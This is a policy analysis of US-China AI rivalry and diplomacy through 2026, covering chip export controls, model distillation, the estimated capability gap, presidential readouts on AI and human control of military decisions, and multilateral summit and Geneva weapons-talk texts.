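Bessent said on 20 November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 because the Chinese were trying to build up their own chip industry, AsiaOne reported. But China's top AI companies wanted more computing power, particularly for work that domestic chips still could not do, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published after the presidents' meeting in May 2026. Chinese officials had slowed the purchases because they were arguing over whether American chips would make the country more dependent. Until November, companies could also rent newer chips abroad, which must have made the H200 less attractive. If orders pick up now, it will probably be because Beijing needs the computing power more than it fears the dependence.

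China has surprised Washington with its own chips before. In September 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although US controls were meant to stop Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometres (a smaller number means a more advanced process). But an AI developer needs thousands of chips, each far larger than a phone processor.

### Distillation, open weights and rare earths

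Chinese developers can also save computing power by distilling American models, which takes hundreds of thousands or millions of queries. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire, a fellow there, says distillation replaces a significant part of an enormously expensive training process at almost no cost. American companies distil their own large models into smaller ones, but their terms of service forbid others to do it. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned chips in Thailand to train K3 on data taken illicitly from American models. Bessent called the practice "IP theft".

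How much distillation contributes is uncertain. McGuire notes that K3 often identifies itself as Claude, the American company Anthropic's model, and resembles it in style. This suggests distillation, though a model could pick up some of this from the many Claude answers on the public internet. The blogger scaling01 (2026) found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that leading Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on one popular index since about August to October 2025, despite having less computing power and data. Distillation would explain this, but so would the advantage of following developers who have already shown what works. Better evidence came in November 2026, when a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had helped to delay GLM-5.5, the next large model from Z.ai (also called Zhipu). If blocking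 distillation delays a model, distillation was presumably contributing a fair amount.

Publishing a model's weights, or parameters, helps Chinese companies win users abroad, because customers can run the model on other people's chips while the developer keeps its own for training. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that the spread of these models has raised concern in Washington. China still depends on American hardware, however. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it too large for an ordinary computer, and nearly all the cloud chips that can run it come from US firms. McGuire concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology. Publishing weights also lets users remove a model's safeguards fairly easily, and the developer cannot take the model back.

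China's strongest means of retaliation lies outside AI, in rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. China refines most of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced controls that would have covered even foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the US controls foreign-made chips. After Trump and Xi met in Busan later that month, China suspended these controls until November 2026. In September 2026 the two governments extended their trade truce by two months (García Herrero, 2026, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*).

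### How large the gap is

Estimates of the gap in models made during 2026 range from "effectively closed" to most of a year.

| Estimate | Date | Gap | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index | March | 2.7% | Difference in score between the best models |
| CAISI | April | 8 months | A set of tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June | 6% | Difference in performance, down from 9% in May |
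| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | July | 1.5 months | Time since US models scored what K3 scores |
| scaling01, Epoch Capabilities Index | July | 4.4 to 5.3 months | The same, on an index that allows for difficulty |
| US and UK governments | July | About 6 months | Tests of K3's hacking ability |
| Progress Index | December | 93 days | Time for Kimi K3.1 Pro to match a closed US model |

Sources disagree about the size of the gap partly because they use different units. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent in the joint US-UK test, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. McGuire puts the gap in the same assessment at about six months, which sounds much closer than a score less than half as high. The gap also looks tiny in the 2.7 percent figure that Caixin Global (2026) took from the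 Stanford report and in China Daily's 3 percent. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's conclusion that the gap has "effectively closed".

The choice of tests matters more. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, useful work that Chinese developers' models do well. Epoch AI's index uses a statistical model from educational testing, in which the expected score on a test is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50 percent. Epoch fits these numbers to all the results at once, so success on a hard test counts for more than on an easy one. On this scale, scaling01 put K3 at about 155.5, between two American models from earlier in 2026. In hard mathematics,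 K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old.

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. A government that fears a decisive lead would care more about how long China will need to match the best American model. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected users in April 2026, scaling01 estimated 8.6 months from Moonshot's own trend and 11 months from the trend for all Chinese models. American companies also have stronger models they haven't released, which public indexes cannot include. By December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported both the 93-day lag and a deficit of 11 to 12 points to the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag for released models seems to be roughly four to eight months, with less in everyday programming and more in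 mathematics and hacking.

Estimates of compute are rougher. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 33 times the 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Analysts calculate these figures from a model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Both estimates date from 2025, and Epoch labels them "speculative". National totals are also uncertain, because some counts assign a chip in Malaysia that trains a Chinese model to Malaysia and others assign it to China, and because official records omit smuggled chips.

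The United States is far ahead in spending. Caixin Global reports private investment in American AI of $285.9 billion, almost half of the $581.7 billion invested in AI worldwide. The largest American cloud companies had issued more than $350 billion in bonds in 2026 by late September, according to García Herrero, and lenders were charging them about 0.37 percentage points more than comparable borrowers. Chinese spending is smaller and comes partly from the state. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, roughly $50 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, and the state set up a 344 billion yuan chip fund in 2024. Private investment figures leave out much of this state money, so they exaggerate the American lead somewhat. The two countries also differ in what they can build with the money. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 American data centre projects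 worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while China has been adding power plants much faster than the United States.

On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, American models' share of the text processed fell from about 70 percent to 30 percent in a year. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5. If all American models charged GPT-5.5's price and all the others charged V4 Flash's, American companies would still collect about 94 percent of the money. Actual prices vary more than that (K3 costs $3), but volume is clearly a poor guide to revenue.

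### Do the controls buy time for safety?

Supporters of chip controls argue that a longer lead lets the United States develop AI more cautiously. This works only if the controls slow Chinese developers and the United States uses the extra time for caution.

There is some evidence of delay. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, anonymous sources told Reuters. KIberblick calculates that Kimi K4 would then not appear until mid-2027. With yearly releases, the average age of Moonshot's newest model would rise from three months to six. If each new model came as close to the frontier as before, the company would therefore fall three months further behind on average, and other Chinese developers might fill part of the gap. Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the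 company says, performs like models three or four times its size.

There is little sign that anyone is using the time that export controls could provide. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that developers "pace the frontier", combined with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang resisted it. The November rule, however, requires no American company to slow down or test anything, and controls on China don't ease the pressure American developers put on one another to cut corners. The controls do make a slowdown at home less risky, and tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation as an influence on Chinese capability that the United States could address. So the controls could provide time for safety if Washington or the companies chose to use it that way.

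The opposing claim is that controls push China to do without American chips. Rhodium Group described the 2023 rules as a bet that time was on America's side even as China sped up its search for substitutes. Beijing hesitated even when Washington offered to sell it the H200, which suggests that the push is real and that relaxing the rules does not easily reverse it, since a country that has been cut off once will plan for it to happen again. But replacing American chips takes years, and McGuire's point about K3 suggests that China's dependence was still growing in mid-2026. Controls are probably slowing China now while making it harder to slow later.

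In talks on risk, chip controls are a much greater obstacle to a promise that would limit the competition than to one that leaves it alone. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, warned of a cycle in which every control invites retaliation. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as fearmongering, and a slowdown would indeed have kept the Americans ahead. But Lee thought that Mythos, with its exceptional hacking ability, had given Beijing a reason to want rules on misuse and cyberattacks, because Chinese networks were exposed to a tool that China could not get. The presidents also met in Shenzhen on the day the remote-access rule took effect and, by Bessent's account, still agreed on human control of military AI, so chip controls evidently do not prevent a promise that leaves the competition alone.

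### What the two governments have left unrestricted

The nearest thing to a limit on this competition is a pledge made at Busan in October 2025 that neither side would take steps the other saw as a major escalation, especially in export controls on chips and rare earths. Triolo considered reaffirming the pledge the central purpose of the Beijing summit in May 2026, but the two sides did not appear to do so. Even if both kept the pledge, it would restrain only trade measures, and they could still train, publish or copy any model. In May the governments created boards for trade and investment. In September they extended their trade truce, but Xi did not agree to slow AI down.

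No joint statement up to the Shenzhen meeting limits how much computing power either country may use or how much money it may spend. None restricts the release of model weights or defines when distillation counts as theft. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the November meeting without breaking any promise on AI, and China can still order as few H200s as it likes. The truce that keeps the rare-earth controls suspended is temporary, and AsiaOne reported that the presidents would apparently decide its future at their next meeting, in Miami in mid-December.

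## What the two governments have told each other since 2023

American and Chinese presidents met six times between November 2023 and November 2026, and AI came up each time, sometimes only in passing. Very little of what they said about it appears in the same words in both governments' published accounts. The clearest sentence the accounts share dates from 2024 and is about nuclear weapons. The source for the broadest promise is a television interview Bessent gave after the Shenzhen meeting.

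| Meeting | What concerned AI | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Government talks on AI risks (both readouts) | First talks six months later |
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views between officials (two separate accounts) | No second round under Biden |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (both readouts) | No published steps to apply it |
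| Busan, October 2025 | AI as a promising area for cooperation (China's readout) | A truce on trade, then a summit in Beijing |
| Beijing, May 2026 | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI | The two sides formally set it up in September |
| New York, September 2026 | AI on the agenda of the trade negotiators (Chinese and American accounts) | Agreement on an incident channel within a week |
| The White House, September 2026 | The dialogue and the incident channel (both texts) | Plans for another exchange in November |
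| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans in military decisions (Bessent only); AI under human control (Xi, in China's readout) | A further meeting due in Miami in December |

### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through talks between the two governments. China's readout also listed government talks on AI among the results, and these talks were the only AI commitment the two accounts shared. A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, had reported that the presidents would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones and out of the control of nuclear warheads. Neither readout included such a pledge.

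Officials took six months to arrange the first talks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, agreed in Bangkok in January 2024 to hold them in the spring, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. Before the talks, American officials told reporters that US restrictions on technology exports were not up for negotiation.

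The Chinese delegation most wanted to discuss those restrictions. In its account of the day, the Foreign Ministry complained of American "suppression" of China in AI and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. The White House reported that its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Both governments called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint text and set no date for a second round.

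Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary included the same point, so neither government can easily disown it. Both accounts also contained a vaguer commitment to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". This rules out almost nothing, since few governments would describe their own weapons programmes as reckless.

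The sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them, not the software that warns of an attack, plans targets or advises the leader who decides. If a program wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president who believed the report ordered a launch, the president would still have kept the promise, because a human made the decision. Neither government has published how it would apply the sentence or show the other that it was doing so.

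### Why China hesitated

Washington had publicly asked for the nuclear commitment more than six months earlier. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, said that the United States, Britain and France had clearly committed themselves to leaving nuclear decisions to people, and that he would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. China did not publicly explain why it took until November, so its reasons have to be inferred from its wider policy on nuclear weapons and from other events that year.

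China probably objected less to the idea itself than to the discussions it might lead to. Its government has long held that the countries with the largest arsenals should disarm first. The Pentagon put China's stockpile at about 600 warheads in 2024, when the United States had about 3,700. A conversation about who decides on nuclear use soon leads to warning systems, command posts and how quickly forces can fire, and a country with a smaller arsenal has more reason to keep such things secret. China had also proposed a treaty in which the nuclear powers would promise one another not to strike first, but Washington wasn't interested. China may have thought it a poor bargain to accept the American sentence while getting nothing for its own proposal.

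Taiwan was a further obstacle. In July 2024 China suspended its arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to the island, eight months after the two had resumed them. If this was the main reason for the delay, the wording hardly mattered, and Beijing was withholding something Washington wanted because of an unrelated dispute. That would fit the timing fairly well. China accepted the sentence at Biden's last meeting with Xi, after Trump had won the election, when an agreement could help steady relations before a less predictable president took office. None of this shows that Chinese leaders ever wanted to let a machine make launch decisions.

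### Why the talks lapsed, and how they resumed

Biden left office in January 2025 without a second round of the Geneva talks. The American election had made one hard to plan, and the delegations also disagreed about what to discuss. The Americans wanted to talk about the risks of AI but not about chips. The Chinese wanted to include chips because the United States was restricting their access to them. A second meeting on the same terms would probably have gone much like the first.

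The new administration had other priorities. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. By April 2025 the United States and China had put tariffs of more than 100 percent on each other's goods, and for most of that year officials on both sides were busy with tariffs and rare earths.

AI came up again, briefly, when the two presidents met at Busan on 30 October 2025. According to China's readout, Xi named it as one of several areas with good prospects for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The White House fact sheet covered rare earths, fentanyl and soybeans but did not mention cooperation on AI. The two sides' pledge at Busan to avoid major escalation concerned trade, but it may also have helped AI diplomacy, because after the truce the presidents could plan to visit each other.

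When Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments revived the idea of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Biden and Xi had promised government talks at Woodside two and a half years earlier. Wang had reported before Trump's trip that the two sides might take the 2024 nuclear understanding further, but the AI passages they published in September don't mention nuclear weapons. China's motives had changed somewhat since 2024, when its officials mainly complained about being denied technology. By May 2026, as Lee observed, Beijing had its own reason to want rules on misuse because of Anthropic's Mythos.

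### One agreement in two texts

The next round of talks took place in New York on 20 September 2026, when Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, to discuss trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in its headline but gives it only one sentence, at the end. The Americans seem to have taken the subject more seriously than that suggests. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused that weekend on creating a channel for AI incidents.

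Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, but the officials who negotiate tariffs, Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, now handle AI. They meet regularly and, unlike the Geneva delegations, can offer something in return for a promise on AI. But a dispute over soybeans can now delay talks about AI accidents, and neither man commands any military forces.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) shortly before midnight on the last day. About six hours later Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, confirmed the AI items in a bulletin, *Urgent* (2026). That evening, Beijing time, it published the full list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with AI as the seventh of the eight items. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the same wording from China's State Council,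 its cabinet, beside the American version.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
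| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two passages are so alike that officials must have negotiated one text and then adapted it. Their descriptions of the purpose and the channel differ in only one term. The text therefore ranks above an ordinary readout, although the governments did not issue it as a joint statement. Neither passage limits what either country may build or do, and neither mentions weapons or human control.

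The dates matter least of the small differences between the two versions. "By November" could mean before the month began, but if it included November itself, both versions fit the presidents' meeting due in Shenzhen on 19 November. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the "next exchange" to be that meeting. If so, the first session of the new dialogue was only a conversation between two presidents who also had tariffs and Taiwan to discuss. The word "next" also suggests that both governments counted an earlier conversation as part of the dialogue, most likely the one in New York or Beijing.

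The US text uses "SI" where China's uses "AI". The two passages probably cover the same systems for now. But if Congress reserved "SI" for the most capable models, as Lieu predicts, the United States could argue that the channel did not cover an accident with an ordinary model, while China's text would still include it.

Berkowitz reported that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list does not mention this agreement and calls the technology AI throughout. Perhaps Xi politely accepted that Americans would use their own word, and the White House turned this into an agreement. The dispute is trivial, but it shows that the administration was willing to announce a joint agreement that China's text, published within a day, did not support. The same administration made the Shenzhen claim two months later.

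Chinese officials also went beyond the agreed text. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports Wang Yi's account of the visit, in which the presidents agreed to make good use of the dialogue and to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The agreed passage mentions only exchanging views on risks, which is much less than preventing misuse together. American hacking models had also made misuse an urgent issue for China. Each government seems to have supplemented the common text with an issue it cared about.

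The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described this as speeding up existing work. China listed it after the eight numbered items and did not connect it to AI. An arrangement on military AI might have fitted naturally here, since the people who would have to carry it out were already negotiating.

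### What each side wanted before Shenzhen

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and to exchange practices "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

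Nine days before the presidents met, Bessent was already describing human judgment as a topic for experts to compare notes on, without mentioning armed forces. In the same speech he warned that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China. Trump wanted less than Bessent did. He had agreed to the channel in September but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An exchange of information suited both men because it did not oblige any American company to change its plans.

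Xi wanted cooperation on a larger scale, or at least wanted to be seen offering it. He had urged human control of AI at the White House in September, and Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, reported that he did so again in general terms on the eve of the November meeting. He risked little by offering cooperation. China trails at the frontier, so shared limits would slow the Americans more, and if Trump refused, Xi would still look like the responsible one. The offer could still be sincere, since a government can worry about losing control of AI and also see an advantage in talking about it.

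### Taking the Shenzhen claim apart

Reports on the day of the meeting described disagreement. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump argued that rules might slow innovation, while Xi wanted people to keep control of AI. Bessent announced the agreement on military decisions the next day. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

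The White House published a fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), on 20 November, the day of Bessent's interview. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the military promise. This is odd, because Bessent counted the promise among the trip's major achievements. In September the White House had put even the name of the technology in writing.

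Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's readout of the meeting, has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Elsewhere, the readout recorded an agreement to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". It also reported Trump's remarks on Taiwan and on keeping up the momentum in relations, but attributed nothing to him about AI. It did not mention military decisions.

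China's Foreign Ministry had used almost the same words as Xi in October 2023, in a passage of its Global AI Governance Initiative about making AI trustworthy, so his phrase isn't evidence of a new military promise either. It could apply equally to a missile, a chatbot or a power grid. An American official who heard it in Shenzhen might have taken it as agreement with something more specific that Trump had just said.

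Bessent's own wording also varied. AsiaOne quotes three versions from the one interview:

1. Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
2. SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
3. "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

They sound alike, but an armed force could keep one and break another.

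| Case | Version 1: any decision | Version 2: no autonomy in major actions | Version 3: no launch of a major operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down a missile in automatic mode while the crew watches | Kept, if watching counts as involvement | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| A drone finds and attacks a single radar by itself | Broken, unless launching the drone counts as involvement | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |
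| A general orders an air campaign, and software then chooses and strikes every target | Broken, unless the general's order counts as involvement | Broken | Kept |
| An officer approves hundreds of suggested targets in a few minutes | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The third row shows the largest gap. Version 3 requires a person only at the start of an operation. It would permit machines to conduct a war that people had started, which is close to what worries many critics of military AI. Version 2 would forbid that, but it depends on what counts as a "major" action, which neither government has defined. Version 1 has the widest scope but may require the least, because "involved" is so vague.

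Bessent was summarising in a live interview, so it would be unfair to read his words as a legal text. His general point that people should stay in charge of war is clear enough. According to AsiaOne, he also described the agreement as requiring "other safeguards", without naming them. But because the promise is unwritten, its clarity depends on how it is reported, and a Chinese officer trying to carry it out would not know which version applied.

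There are three plausible accounts of what happened. The presidents may have agreed on the military point, and China may have left it out of its short readout. They may have exchanged general remarks about human control that Bessent later made more specific. Or Trump may have proposed the idea and taken Xi's failure to object as consent. The second seems the most likely. The first is possible, but when China accepted the nuclear sentence in Lima, and the dialogue and the channel in September, its own accounts included the wording. China also had little reason to leave out a promise that matched what Xi had been saying all autumn, unless its military objected to the detail.

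China's government does not appear to have confirmed or denied Bessent's account since. A denial would have been awkward, because it would have meant saying publicly that China had not agreed to keep humans in military decisions. Its silence is therefore weak evidence of what Xi said, though it leaves China free to say later that it promised nothing specific. Udinmwen wrote on 28 November that Washington had meanwhile tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies, which is unlikely to have made Beijing more willing to give details.

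The Shenzhen promise would cover far more than the Lima sentence. Any reasonable reading of it includes nuclear weapons, since launching one is a major military action, and it would extend to conventional war, where armies already use AI. But both governments included the Lima sentence in their accounts, while the only record of the Shenzhen promise that officials could quote is Bessent's remarks. If the two governments disagreed about whether a Chinese drone or an American targeting program had crossed a line, the Lima sentence would not cover the case, and they would have only those remarks to cite.

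### What remains open before Miami

The presidents are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of 2026. They told each other in September that they intended to attend, according to Xinhua's list. The published agenda is mostly about trade: tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the future of the truce. Bessent told CNBC he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". By early December, neither government had announced a text on AI for the meeting.

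Negotiators could write the military promise into the action plan for "strategic stability" that China says the two sides agreed to draw up in Shenzhen. They could also write it into the memorandum on crisis communication between the militaries, which would put it in front of the officers it is meant to bind. Even a single sentence in both governments' accounts, as in Lima, would settle whether China accepts the promise at all. The two sides would then have to choose between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which could take much longer. China took more than six months to accept the nuclear sentence of 2024, which concerned only one decision about one kind of weapon.

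## What wider groups of countries have pledged

Other governments have been trying for years to bring the United States and China into wider agreements on AI through general AI summits, talks on military AI, and the United Nations. None of the resulting texts is legally binding, because the summit declarations are political commitments and the UN General Assembly can only make recommendations on these subjects. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons could still lead to a treaty, but in November 2026 the participating countries postponed a decision on whether to pursue one.

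In the table, vote counts give the numbers for, against and abstaining.

| Text or vote | What governments supported | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI summits** | | | |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Studying the risks of frontier AI together | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Working out when a model's risks become severe | Signed | Did not sign |
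| Paris statement, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Wider access to AI, voluntary projects | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing, shared alerts about incidents | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| **Military AI** | | | |
| The Hague Call to Action, February 2023 | Responsible military use, further discussion | Signed | Signed |
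| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Legal reviews, testing, the ability to switch systems off | Led | Did not sign |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Human control in nuclear decisions, among other principles | Signed | Did not sign |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Human responsibility, clear chains of command | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Drafting an instrument by 2028 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
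| **United Nations** | | | |
| Resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Safe AI for development | Led | Co-sponsored |
| Resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Help for poorer countries in using AI | Co-sponsored | Led |
| Autonomous weapons, committee vote, 2023 (164–5–8) | Collecting governments' views | For | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 (164–6–7) | Finishing the Geneva draft with a view to negotiations | Against | Abstained |
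| Military AI, 2025 (167–5–5) | Informal exchanges in Geneva | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 (118–9–44) | Human control of the whole command system | Against | Not against |
| Members of the scientific panel, February 2026 (117–2–2) | Appointing 40 experts | Against | For |

### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the danger together. China's signature was a success for the hosts, but the declaration did not require any government to do anything differently.

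At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU made a slightly more specific pledge to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer added safeguards. Chinese officials attended, but China did not sign. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, went further than its government by joining 15 other companies in a parallel pledge to set such thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to build or release a model that would exceed them.

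The two countries reversed positions in Paris in February 2025. China was among about 60 countries that signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused, and Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, although the statement contained no regulation. A year later, in New Delhi, both countries joined 84 others in signing a declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary projects.

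France tried again with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Its signatories promised to allow outside testing of models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Only six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies that build the leading American models may matter more here than a government would, but Google and Meta did not sign.

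### The summits on military AI

A separate series of summits deals with what its organisers call responsible AI in the military domain. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action in which they acknowledged the risks and invited more discussion. The United States and China have not both endorsed any later text from these summits.

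The United States presented its own Political Declaration at the same meeting and revised it that November. Countries that endorse it say they will review their systems for compliance with the laws of war, test them, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed it, but China has not. Doing so would have meant joining an American project on terms other countries had already set.

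Diplomats at the September 2024 Seoul summit on military AI softened their text to gain signatures. About 60 countries endorsed the resulting Blueprint for Action, which calls for "appropriate human involvement" in military AI, including appropriate measures relating to human judgment and control over the use of force. Each government can decide what is appropriate. The phrase could cover a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or perhaps an officer whose only role was to activate the system the day before.

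The sentence on nuclear weapons was firmer. It called for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about their use. The United States had put almost the same words into the first version of its Political Declaration and then dropped them from the revised one, probably to make endorsement easier. When they reappeared in Seoul they carried several reassurances:

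- "Critical to" leaves each government to judge which actions count.
- "Sovereign" tells the nuclear powers that nobody else gets a say in the decision.
- A further clause about the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons is there for countries that dislike any text treating those weapons as permanent.

China still did not sign, and neither did about 30 other governments present. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted the narrower sentence on nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence lacks the earlier text's word "informing", which would have extended it to warning and planning software. The narrower wording may not fully explain why Xi accepted it, since he was also now dealing only with an American president.

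By the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, softening the text no longer won broad support. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, and neither the United States nor China signed. The text covered human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Even its passage on sharing information about national oversight applied only where national security allowed. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted.

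### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. All 128 must agree to any decision, so each has a veto. The United States and Russia once vetoed references to human control as a critical issue, according to *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

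A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, does the drafting. Its *Rolling text* (2025) described autonomous weapons in much the usual way, but the description was provisional until the members agreed on the whole text. In September 2026 they agreed on a text with a definition, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The members then met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. Around 100 countries supported the proposal, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, according to Edwards (2026) in *US will say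 "no" to global ban on killer robots*. That is more countries than the CCW has as members, so some of them could not have voted there.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the final night. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies describe the same outcome. The supporters had wanted to "negotiate" a "protocol", which would have been binding. To win over Russia and the United States, they accepted a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. By 2 a.m. on the Saturday, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal status left open. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By 3:30, the proposal no longer included the phrase, and "elaborate"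 had replaced "negotiate".

The experts now have two years to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting, called this a significant step forward. Campaigners disagreed, but it is some progress, because the group's earlier mandate was only to "consider and formulate" a set of elements for an instrument (United Nations, 2025). But any one of the 128 members can still block the instrument in 2028.

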